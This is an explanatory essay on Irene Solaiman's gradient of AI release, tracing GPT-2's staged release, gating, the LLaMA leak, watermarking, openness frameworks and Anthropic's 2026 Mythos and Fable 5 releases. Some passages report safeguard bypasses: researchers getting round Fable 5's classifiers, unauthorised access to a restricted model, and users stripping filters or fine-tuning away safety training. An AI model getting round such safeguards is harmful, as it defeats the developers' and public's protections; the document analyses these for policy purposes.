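# Irene Solaiman's gradient of generative AI release

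## What is the gradient of release, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The gradient of release orders the ways developers make generative AI systems available to others, from fully closed to fully open. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, proposed it in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which came out as a preprint in February 2023. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held that June.

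A generative AI system produces text, images, audio or video. At its core is a model, which stores what it learned in training as a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The system's components are the parts a developer can share or withhold, including the weights, training data, code and documentation. A developer can also let people use a model without sharing any of these. With hosted access, people type into a web page or chat window and the model runs on the developer's servers. With application programming interface (API) access, the user's own software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, which makes larger and more systematic use possible.

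Solaiman's six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Downloadable means that people can copy the weights but the developer withholds other components, while fully open means that the public gets everything.

Solaiman's framework was a response to people describing AI systems as either open or closed, which grouped together systems with different levels of access. In a podcast episode, *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems* (Hendrix, 2023), she complained of hearing only a "binary conversation of open versus closed". People used "closed" both for DeepMind's language model Gopher, which nobody outside the company could query, and for OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved outsiders could build products on. Meta let people have the weights of its OPT-175B model, but outsiders could not easily find the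 exact data behind it, so Solaiman classes it as downloadable and keeps "fully open" for systems such as BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community. She also wanted the debate, which had focused on the model alone, to consider whole systems, including their training data. In *Beyond Release* (2025), she later shifted the question from whether developers release a system to whether people can actually use it.

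### The GPT-2 release

Solaiman had faced the problem while working at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI did so because people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI had built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that a model learns. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

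This was staged release, in which a developer puts a system out in steps and uses the time between them for research and monitoring. Larger models tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI hoped that experience with a small one would inform its decision about releasing the next. Four outside institutions studied the model in the meantime. Cornell University, for instance, studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute examined what extremists could do with GPT-2. OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse.

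It is debatable how much that finding supports the method. Solaiman and colleagues say that well-resourced groups, such as those working for states, are hard to observe, so the finding is reassuring only about weaker adversaries. OpenAI also could not control the timetable alone. Researchers at Brown University copied the work and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

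EFF, the digital-rights group, also objected on principle. It warned that OpenAI's decision threatened a culture of open publication and might teach large private laboratories that withholding was acceptable. It asked OpenAI to at least give academic researchers the full model. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people still recommend staged release to AI companies but mean something vaguer by it than OpenAI did in 2019.

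In the GPT-2 report, first author Irene Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and wrote of an "urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks". Solaiman's gradient, published four years later, reads as a partial answer to that need.

### Earlier attempts to get past "release or not"

In 2021 Girish Sastry published a commentary with Stanford University that argued for looking beyond the choice between "release" and "not release". He wrote that "there may be a vast and underexplored design space of release options".

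Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explored one part of that space. He treats a model's weights as both a file that people can copy and pass on and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. A developer who shares the file can't take the tool back, but one who keeps the file on its own servers can let others use the tool, set rules for its use, monitor what they do with it and later withdraw a capability. Shevlane calls this structured access and uses GPT-3 as an early example.

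Shevlane also gives a good example of what goes wrong when a developer seeks the same control by releasing only some of the pieces. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then couldn't get any text out of it, while others found replacement code online and had the complete chatbot. Neither outcome separated good uses from bad ones. Shevlane concludes that no intermediate amount of technical information lets people do only beneficial things.

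Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022) addressed who should decide how models are released. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* described a field in which each developer set its own rules. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released models broadly, OpenAI offered the public an API, and Google and DeepMind published only papers for their largest models. Liang and colleagues divided a release into what the developer shares, with whom, when and how. They proposed a board to review researchers' access requests one at a time, so that norms would develop from individual cases. The board would make recommendations, but the developer would make the final decision.

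Solaiman commented on a draft of that proposal, and Percy Liang later commented on a draft of hers. Their proposal covered only access for research, not commercial products, whereas Solaiman's gradient includes products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Liang and colleagues also wanted to get away from what they called a "simplistic one-dimensional view", but Solaiman returned to a single line, which a policymaker can take in at a glance.

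### What a developer can share

Solaiman sorts a system's components into three groups before ranking releases. One is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine it.

Another group helps outsiders analyse risk. It includes the training data, the data for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), and documentation of how the developer chose and collected both. It also includes information about the people whose ratings shaped the model and the results of any tests the developer ran. Companies may withhold this material to protect intellectual property or privacy, or because the people concerned never consented to its release.

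The remaining group helps outsiders rebuild the model. It includes the training code, training logs, a technical paper on the training process, and settings such as the batch size (how many examples the model processes at a time). The reasons for keeping these secret are competition, intellectual property and misuse.

Solaiman concedes that the groups overlap. Rebuilding the same model requires its original training data, which she places under risk analysis, and researchers can study replication materials for signs of bias. Her claim that replication components carry a high risk of misuse is less well supported. She cites work on GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber made by fine-tuning an existing open model on posts from a notorious message board. That case seems to show the danger of releasing weights at least as much as the danger of releasing training code.

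Still, the sorting is useful because it explains how a company can publish a model's weights without letting outsiders find out what went into it, or publish a detailed paper about a model that nobody else can use.

### Power against risk, and six things to weigh

Solaiman sees the same tension in every release decision. Closed development concentrates power in the few organisations that can afford it, while open development shares that power but also spreads harm if the developer has not thought about the consequences. As systems become more open, outsiders can audit and study them more easily, but the developer finds it harder to control how people use them. She lists six considerations for anyone deciding how to release a system.

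The first concern is concentration of power. Large technology companies have the data, computing infrastructure and commercial channels to influence how AI systems behave and where the field goes next. Many are in Western countries, but people all over the world use their systems, which can impose one culture's values on others. Solaiman argues that publishing a system does not fully solve this, because further work on it may still serve the company's interests.

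Her next concern is disparate performance and social harm. A system built with fewer perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups or to repeat prejudices against them. Measuring these failures depends heavily on culture and context, so she wants researchers to work with the affected communities. This is an argument for giving more people access, although a biased system also does more harm when more people use it.

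The risk of misuse is a reason to keep systems closed. Solaiman's examples are deepfakes, disinformation and illegal material, and she expects the range of harms to widen as systems improve. Limiting access prevents some misuse but not all, since attackers can do damage even when they can only send queries to a model. She cites work in which researchers extracted pieces of training data this way.

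Auditability concerns who inspects a system and how much access they need. Inspectors have to examine the system both before and after deployment, because some effects appear only in use, when they may be hard to trace to a particular system. Even a published data set can go unexamined in practice, because few tools exist for analysing data sets as large as those behind generative models.

Solaiman reports that there is no agreement on who should be accountable when a system contributes to harm, or even on what counts as harm, which she says might include the opportunities people lose by not having access. A more open system is likely to reach more people, so it has more chances to hurt someone. In a 2022 survey she cites, researchers working on language technology were split over blame, with about half saying that professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

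The last consideration is the value judgments behind any limit on access. Someone has to decide what a system may produce, and the answer varies with religion, culture and law. Solaiman's example is sexual content. Some cultures do not regard it as inherently unsafe, local laws may restrict it, and a filter may be unable to distinguish it from ordinary nudity or detect whether the people shown consented. Hugging Face had to make such a judgment about GPT-4chan. Solaiman told Hendrix that the model was not especially capable and that the company took it down because of what it produced.

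Solaiman gives no weights or thresholds for these considerations, and she told Hendrix that no one spot on the gradient is the safest. A developer who works through the list will know what is at stake in a release but will still have to choose a point on the gradient, so the difficulty that she and her colleagues reported in 2019 largely remains.

### The evidence from 2018 to 2022

In the paper, Solaiman also placed prominent generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 on the gradient, according to their original method of release. GPT-2 therefore counts as staged, although anyone can download it today.

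Release was fairly open until GPT-2, after which developers more often closed or limited access. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end. The more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. After 2021 the number of new systems rose sharply, and so did the number of closed ones. Google and DeepMind appeared most often at the closed end, while OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without shutting it off. The most open systems came largely from smaller organisations founded to be open, such as EleutherAI.

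Solaiman says that her sample is not exhaustive. It leaves out fine-tuned and updated versions of models. It also does not compare capability across kinds of output, because no standard measure exists, so a modest image generator and a leading one count the same. Because she records only the original release, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 stays under hosted access even though the company opened an API to it seven months later. The charts therefore probably make the field of late 2022 look more closed than it was. Any such chart must also omit systems that companies never announced, which makes the field look more open than it was.

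In the interview, Solaiman called GPT-2 an inflection point. Her data can support that only loosely, because they begin in 2018 and include little more than a year of the open period before GPT-2. They also can't distinguish caution from commercial motives. Powerful models may call for more caution, but they are also expensive to build and valuable to sell, and Shevlane notes that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons.

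Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a finding by Britain's competition regulator that by August 2023 open release was the most common approach among publicly disclosed models. Yet Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes OpenAI as moving further from openness with GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Google as keeping its innovations to itself. These accounts can both be right, because a count of models gives a small laboratory's release the same weight as GPT-4. Open release can therefore be the most common choice while some of the leading companies close their strongest systems.

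Solaiman had a stake in the subject, because Hugging Face employed her and funded the research. The company hosts models and data sets for download, and she told Hendrix that it works mainly towards the open end of her gradient, so rules against open release would hurt its business. She also worked on two of the paper's main examples, GPT-2 and BLOOM. Hugging Face led BLOOM, and she is one of its many authors. She told Hendrix that she was not an "open source fundamentalist", and she writes frankly in the paper about the harm that open systems can do. Outsiders can check the six levels against the public record, so the funding matters more for judgments that nobody can check in that way, such as how to weigh the risk of concentrated power against the risk of misuse.

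## What does each level of release allow, and where does it fail?

The biggest change along the gradient comes between API access and downloadable weights, where the developer gives up the control that Shevlane called structured access.

### Fully closed systems

A system is fully closed when nobody outside the developer can access any part of it. Sometimes only one team inside has access, and Solaiman counts systems whose existence is secret as the most closed. Her examples, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen, are less extreme because the companies announced them publicly.

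Outsiders who have no access to a model can neither misuse it nor check it. They see only the samples the developer chooses to show. Solaiman gives the example of published pictures that include only animals or human silhouettes. Such pictures reveal little about how a system depicts people, which is where many biases would appear.

A developer can also give chosen testers access to an unreleased model. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tried to break the model's safeguards alongside Anthropic's staff in the weeks before launch. The public could not yet use Fable 5, but it was no longer fully closed in Solaiman's strict sense.

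### Staged release

With staged release, what outsiders can do depends on which stage the release has reached. With GPT-2, they got the full model only at the final stage. Staged release allows time for research and monitoring, but the developer can lose control of the timetable.

In 2022, a leak cut short Stability AI's staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first let people use the model on its servers and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. She also says that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years, so 12 days was too short for such research. Stability AI was going to publish the weights anyway, which limits how much harm can be blamed on the leak, but the company lost the chance to fix problems first or to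 change its mind about releasing them.

### Hosted access and API access

Hosted access lets people use a model without installing anything or knowing how to program. Midjourney's users type a description into a web page or the chat service Discord and get pictures back, while ChatGPT's users hold a conversation. The developer can record what users type, refuse requests and close accounts.

The main benefit of releasing a system through an online interface is that many more kinds of people can try it and find its faults. When Meta released its language model Galactica with an online demonstration, members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation, and Meta took the demonstration down within three days. But the interface is also easy to use for people who want to cause harm, and researchers can do little more with it than enter prompts and see the outputs.

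An API lets customers query a model, and the developer can add other functions, such as letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. OpenAI's original GPT-3 API only answered queries. Solaiman thinks APIs suit structured access because the developer can track what researchers do, and researchers are unlikely to obtain their own modified copy of the model.

The risk is that customers learn or take more than the developer meant to share. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API by running standard tests on them with a tool from EleutherAI. Rival developers can also train their own models on the answers they get, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which customers can use through a chat window or an API, lists distillation among the activities the company's automated filters look for.

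### Downloadable systems

People who download the weights of a system such as Meta's OPT-175B can fine-tune the model and examine its inner workings. Researchers also benefit greatly because nobody can change or withdraw their copy halfway through a study. But the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and Solaiman warns that users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls at this level of release.

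People now usually call such models open-weight. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, listed the most important ones since 2023. Recent entries include gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind an API, so one company can release different models at different levels.

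### Fully open systems

At the open end, EleutherAI published its language model GPT-J together with the Pile, the data set behind it. BLOOM came from a project of more than 1,000 researchers, whose working groups covered topics from the choice of data to the carbon footprint. Solaiman requires only basic access and documentation for each component of a fully open system, so two such systems may still differ in how much detail they offer.

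Beyond what a downloadable model allows, a fully open one lets outsiders trace its behavior back to its training data or try to rebuild it. The added risk is harder to pin down because misuse usually requires only the weights, but Solaiman warns that openness can also help people build dangerous models. If a developer later finds private or illegal material in the data it published, it can't get the copies back.

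Releasing only part of the training data limits what researchers can check. Nvidia, the chipmaker, releases the weights of its Nemotron models and a good amount of their training data, but not all of it. Lambert uses Nemotron as his main example of openness as a spectrum, an idea for which he cites Solaiman's gradient. The research institute Ai2 releases the weights, data and code for its OLMo models, which Lambert helped to build, so he is not a neutral judge of their merits. The latest in his list is Olmo 3, a reasoning model from November 2025. A researcher who wants to know whether a model had already seen the questions in a test can search OLMo's training data, but only the published part of Nemotron's. If she finds nothing there, the questions may still be in the unpublished part.

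By Solaiman's definition Nemotron is downloadable, the same level as a model whose developer publishes the weights and says nothing about the data.

### Gating, and how it fails

Gating means choosing who may have access. A developer chooses this separately from the level of release, so it can offer a hosted model, an API or a set of weights to everybody or only to people it approves. It can't gate a fully open system, which is public by definition.

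A developer that gates access to a hosted model can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, though Solaiman points out that approved users can still share passwords or screens. Users who have downloaded the weights can send the whole model to someone else, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman expected researchers to share models within their own circles, so she called gating unreliable for downloadable systems, though still of some value as a barrier.

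Meta's experience with LLaMA supported Solaiman's argument within weeks of the preprint. Meta released this language model in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through torrents, which let people download files from one another instead of a central server. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

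After LLaMA leaked, Meta could still turn down applicants, but they no longer needed its approval. Its terms restrained only the people who chose to respect them. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca. The team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA* by DeepLearning.AI, an education company. DeepLearning.AI considered this ironic because bad actors would use the leaked model freely.

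Access controls on hosted models can also fail, but the developer may be able to fix them. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, on the day the company announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic could close a route like that, whereas Meta had no way to retrieve the leaked copies of LLaMA.

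### Which safeguards survive a copy

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without using the developer's servers, so the safeguards on those servers no longer apply. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a better version, but it can't find every copy or make anyone replace an old one. The table compares the main safeguards in hosted and API access with the same safeguards in downloadable and fully open systems.

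| Safeguard | Hosted and API access | Downloadable and fully open systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The developer caps how much each user can generate | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Content filters | The developer checks every request and can update the filter | Users can remove the filter |
| Account monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and ban people | The developer sees nothing |
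| Safety training | The developer can retrain the model and replace it for everyone | The training stays in the weights, but users can wear it away with fine-tuning |
| Watermarks | The developer marks output as the model produces it | Users can often generate output without the mark |
| Licences that restrict use | The developer can notice a breach and end access | The terms still apply, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
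| Documentation | It informs users but doesn't stop them | The same |

These safeguards are imperfect even where they apply. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion mainly blocked sexually explicit images and let through violence and gore.

Watermarks have changed the most since Solaiman wrote. In 2023 she wrote that nobody had publicly deployed them at scale in large generative systems. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from new Claude models too. Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic's version builds on one that Google DeepMind published.

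Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) explains how text watermarking works. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after giving each possible next token a probability. At many points, several words would do equally well. The watermarking system uses a secret key and the most recent text to choose which of those words count as matches, then favours them. A reader notices nothing odd because the model could have written any of these words without the watermark. Someone with the key can check whether the text contains more matches than chance would produce. In Every's illustration, the watermarked passage has matches at seven of eight suitable places, and the ordinary passage has matches at four.

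This kind of watermarking happens while the model chooses its words, so it depends on whoever runs the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can use software that ignores the watermarking key. Solaiman cites research into watermarks that would survive tampering and fine-tuning, and those would be more useful to developers who publish weights.

Licences still apply after a model is copied, but they are hard to enforce. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were both released under a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. The model's owner has to discover violations, then spend time and money pursuing them. Many open-weight developers still attach conditions. Lambert's examples include Kimi K3, whose licence requires some companies that run the model as a service to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma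 models allowed it to restrict use remotely, but it replaced them with a standard permissive licence for Gemma 4. Lambert notes that many of these terms have not been tested in court. They probably have the most influence on large companies, which are visible and have something to lose, and the least on anonymous individuals.

Researchers have also proposed encrypting weights so that only people with a key or a trusted device can run them. This would restore some control over copies, but Solaiman cites a finding that many existing methods are vulnerable to attack.

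### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A developer that keeps a model's weights can choose who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to help them find the flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

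Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes Claude Mythos as a "gated research preview". Partners in the programme used the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so on Solaiman's gradient it was API access restricted to partners. The release was also staged, since Anthropic later invited roughly 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by releasing larger versions, whereas Anthropic gave more organisations access to the same model.

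On 9 June Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The staged release of GPT-2, a far weaker model, took nine months from first stage to last.

Anthropic released the new model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's responses. If they detect a high-risk topic in a field such as cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's tests, while Mythos 5 did far better. The same weights can therefore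 be much more or less dangerous depending on the developer's safeguards. Neither form is very transparent. Anthropic published a system card of more than 300 pages, but DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

The classifiers also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests as a margin for error, so that someone who finds a small gap in the defences will usually reach only harmless material.

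Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either form, after learning that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that early testers such as Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it.

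Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous, because in its tests less capable models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

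Hosted release let Anthropic withdraw the model, repair its safeguards and bring it back in less than three weeks, which could be seen as a success. But customers who had broken no rules also lost access because of one government's decision. Lambert lists distrust of such concentrated control among the reasons people want open models. If Anthropic had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using them through the suspension, and the new classifier would not have protected anyone from harmful uses of those copies.

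## Can one line from closed to open describe a release?

Solaiman's gradient puts Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in roughly the same place, although only approved partners can use the first and anyone can use the second. The gradient doesn't show this difference because it combines four questions in one line: when the developer gives access, to whom, by what route, and to which components.

### Four questions on one line

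The gradient places staged release between fully closed and hosted access, although a developer can stage a release almost anywhere on the line. Staging describes the timing of a release, so a staged system also sits at some other level at any given moment. Halfway through the GPT-2 release, for instance, people could download a smaller version while the full model was still closed.

Hosted access, API access and downloading are ways to reach a model. Solaiman notes that hosted and API access cover only the model, not other components such as training data. A company could offer its model only through an API and publish all the training data, and its release would still be classed as API access. Moving from downloadable to fully open changes how many components are available, but not how people reach the model.

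Gating determines who gets access to a system. It isn't a separate level on the line, but a gated system can't count as fully open.

A single line from closed to open can put two quite different releases at the same point. Suppose developer A publishes all of its language model's training data but gives the weights only to researchers it approves, while developer B lets anyone download its model's weights but keeps the data secret. Both models are downloadable by Solaiman's definitions, and neither is "fully open", because A restricts its weights and B withholds its data. But a journalist who wants to know whether her articles are in the training data can check only A's model. A start-up can build a product on B's model today but may never get access to A's.

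Each model is more open than the other in some respect. To rank them, someone has to decide how much access to data matters relative to access to weights, and the gradient gives no rule for this. B's approach is common. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as models with public weights but private training data and training code. Meta's first LLaMA was a little closer to A, because its weights were gated and some of its training data came from the Pile, which is public.

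Solaiman anticipated this objection, writing that the gradient "serves as a framework and does not fully capture the nuance" of a release and its many components. That is a good answer if the gradient is a list of options for developers, since such a list doesn't have to rank every pair of options. The order also works well for describing how much control the developer keeps over the model, and much of the argument about misuse is about that control.

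The case for a single line is weaker where Solaiman uses the gradient to measure release trends. Her charts put a staged system and a downloadable one at different heights, even if the public ends up with the same files a few months later.

### Scoring each component

Several groups kept the idea that openness comes in degrees but stopped using a single line to describe it. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) sorted earlier approaches into gradients, scores and yes-or-no definitions, with Solaiman's paper first among the gradients.

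Their own map divides a model into data sets, code and weights, and subdivides each. Weights, for instance, include the finished base model, fine-tuned versions, and checkpoints, copies saved during training. The hardware and software that run the model are below it on the map, and the product, such as a chat interface, is above it. Any of these parts can have documentation, a licence and safeguards.

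The map is so detailed because people want openness for different purposes. Basdevant and colleagues list 15 benefits, from reproducible research to avoiding dependence on one supplier. A scientist studying how models learn needs the checkpoints, while a hospital that wants to keep patient data on site needs the final weights and a suitable licence. The group deliberately set no minimum requirements, so people can use its map to describe a release but not to decide whether it is open enough. The map also concentrates on systems whose weights people can download, which leaves out much of the range that Solaiman's line covers.

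In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rate each system as open, partial or closed on 14 dimensions and link every rating to public evidence. They illustrate the method with BloomZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, and Meta's Llama 2. The developers of both models presented them as open source. The BloomZ team published its training code, documented its data in detail and wrote peer-reviewed papers. Meta gave out the weights through a request form, shared only the scripts needed to run the model, and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

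Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed 40 text generators that developers described as open. For roughly the bottom third, developers released the weights and little else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this open-washing, which means taking credit for openness while withholding the information outsiders would need to examine a system. They argue that judging openness by one feature, such as the weights or the licence, makes open-washing easy, because a company can qualify as open by releasing the part of the system that is hardest to interpret.

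Each system gets 1 point for every open dimension, 0.5 for every partial one and 0 for every closed one, and the systems are ranked by their totals. The total doesn't show how open a system is on each dimension. A system that is open on seven dimensions and closed on the other seven gets 7 points, and so does a system that is partial on all 14.

The same scoring does separate the two imaginary models. If gated weights count as partial, A scores 1.5 (0.5 for weights and 1 for data) and B scores 1 (1 for weights and 0 for data). But B scores higher if weights count more than twice as much as data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other people may want to weight the dimensions differently, and they predict that companies will lobby for the easiest ones to count most. Scoring still requires a judgement about what matters, but it lets people see and dispute that judgement.

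The project has grown into the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe as rooted partly in Solaiman's paper. They compare openness to press freedom, which has several parts, rather than to temperature, which has one. In the August 2026 version of the index, Ai2's Olmo 3 is near the top, OpenAI's gpt-oss is in the middle and Meta's Llama 3.3 is near the bottom. Solaiman's gradient would put gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 at the same level.

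Nobel and colleagues go further and give each of eight components its own spectrum. The components are computing power (including the electricity for it), data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Data, for example, ranges from Common Crawl, a web archive anyone can use, to image collections that are free only for non-commercial work, to medical records that never leave the company that owns them.

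They argue that opening a component can help one public goal and damage another, so the law should deal with components separately. Published weights help start-ups compete, but nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. A government that worries about one of these effects might do better to subsidise computing power or require documentation than to make a rule about "open AI" as a whole.

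Describing a release by its eight components is more complex than placing it on one line. If each component had only three settings, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, possible kinds of release, compared with Solaiman's six. Nobel and colleagues' own table of ten leading models has no columns for system prompts, applications or labour.

### A yes-or-no definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, chose a fixed threshold. This works well for ordinary software because the code either comes with an approved licence or doesn't. But an AI model has no obvious equivalent of source code. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the training data should count as the source of the weights, or whether the weights are themselves what people need to modify the model.

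The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a system qualifies if its weights, its code, and its training data "or sufficiently detailed information" about the data come under open-source licences. The "or" means that open data isn't required, and *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) reports that critics have objected to this. The rule is also easy to misread as stricter than it is. Nobel and colleagues' table lists the definition as requiring training data under a permissive licence.

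A threshold gives buyers and regulators an answer they can act on, and laws that treat open-source AI differently need one. It also gives no partial credit to a company that publishes weights but discloses nothing else. But it doesn't distinguish between systems that fail. Both imaginary models would probably fail, A because its developer chooses who may have the weights and B because its developer reveals nothing about the data.

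BLOOM is harder to classify. Solaiman uses it as an example of a fully open system, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rank BloomZ among the most open models they surveyed. But BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, which open-source licences can't do, so it would not meet the OSI's definition. Solaiman's levels depend on what people can access, while the OSI's definition also covers what they may do with it.

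In the discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* on the OSI's own forum, one member of the Liesenfeld and Dingemanse partnership warned that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbying, and recommended judging the openness of several components by degree.

Many users seem less concerned about definitions. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found that people on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on personal hardware, judged openness by how useful the released files were, above all the weights. The paper still supports protecting the term "open source", but argues that critics who look only at formal definitions can miss how much people build with partial releases. Members of such a forum tend to have the equipment and skill to use weights, so they are probably the people most likely to find weights sufficient. An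 auditor looking for private information in the training data would want access to that data.

### Who owns the computers

All of these approaches describe what a developer hands over. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raise a different objection in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (*Nature*, 2024). They argue that even an open system leaves power with the companies that own the computing resources needed to build and run AI at scale.

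Nobel and colleagues rely heavily on this work and on an earlier paper by the same three researchers, which is their source for the example of Android. Google published its mobile operating system, and outside developers wrote apps that attracted customers. Google gained and kept users without making it easier for anyone to compete with it in operating systems. Nobel and colleagues see a similar motive in Meta's release of Llama, which encouraged developers to build on Meta's technology and put pressure on rivals that charge for access.

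If Widder, Whittaker and West are right, a developer can move to the open end of the gradient without doing much to reduce the concentration of power, one of Solaiman's main reasons for wanting openness. The argument is strongest for training large models, because a small laboratory that receives all the data and code still can't afford to repeat the work. It is weaker for using a model that someone else has trained, especially a small one. How much weaker depends on what the model costs to run, which the gradient doesn't record. Solaiman noted in 2023 that ordinary hardware couldn't run the largest downloadable models, but this didn't affect where she placed them on the gradient.

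### From available to accessible

Solaiman's later paper *Beyond Release*, written with six co-authors, separates whether a developer has released a component (availability) from whether people can use it (accessibility). Her original gradient covers only availability.

Accessibility has three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run, store or adapt a component. Technical usability includes chat interfaces, APIs, fine-tuning tools and the skill needed to use them. Utility is whether the system meets a particular group's needs, such as support for its language or the ability to read images. The categories overlap, and utility is the least clear-cut, since the languages a model supports depend more on its training than on its release.

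*Beyond Release* applies these ideas to four models that were at the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025, two with open weights and two with closed weights. Developers have since replaced all four models, and prices change quickly, so the comparison describes only that period.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
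| Chips needed to run a private copy | 12 Nvidia H100s | 8 Nvidia H200s | Not possible | Not possible |
| Approximate cost of those chips | $300,000 | $256,000 | – | – |
| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Chat interface available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
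| Languages listed | 8 | More than 70 | 27 | 13 |

The Llama figure comes from a short calculation. The model has 405 billion parameters, and at 16-bit precision each takes up two bytes, so the weights alone need 810 GB of memory. To handle the longest text it accepts, about 128,000 tokens, the model also needs a cache of 123 GB, where it keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and cost about $25,000:

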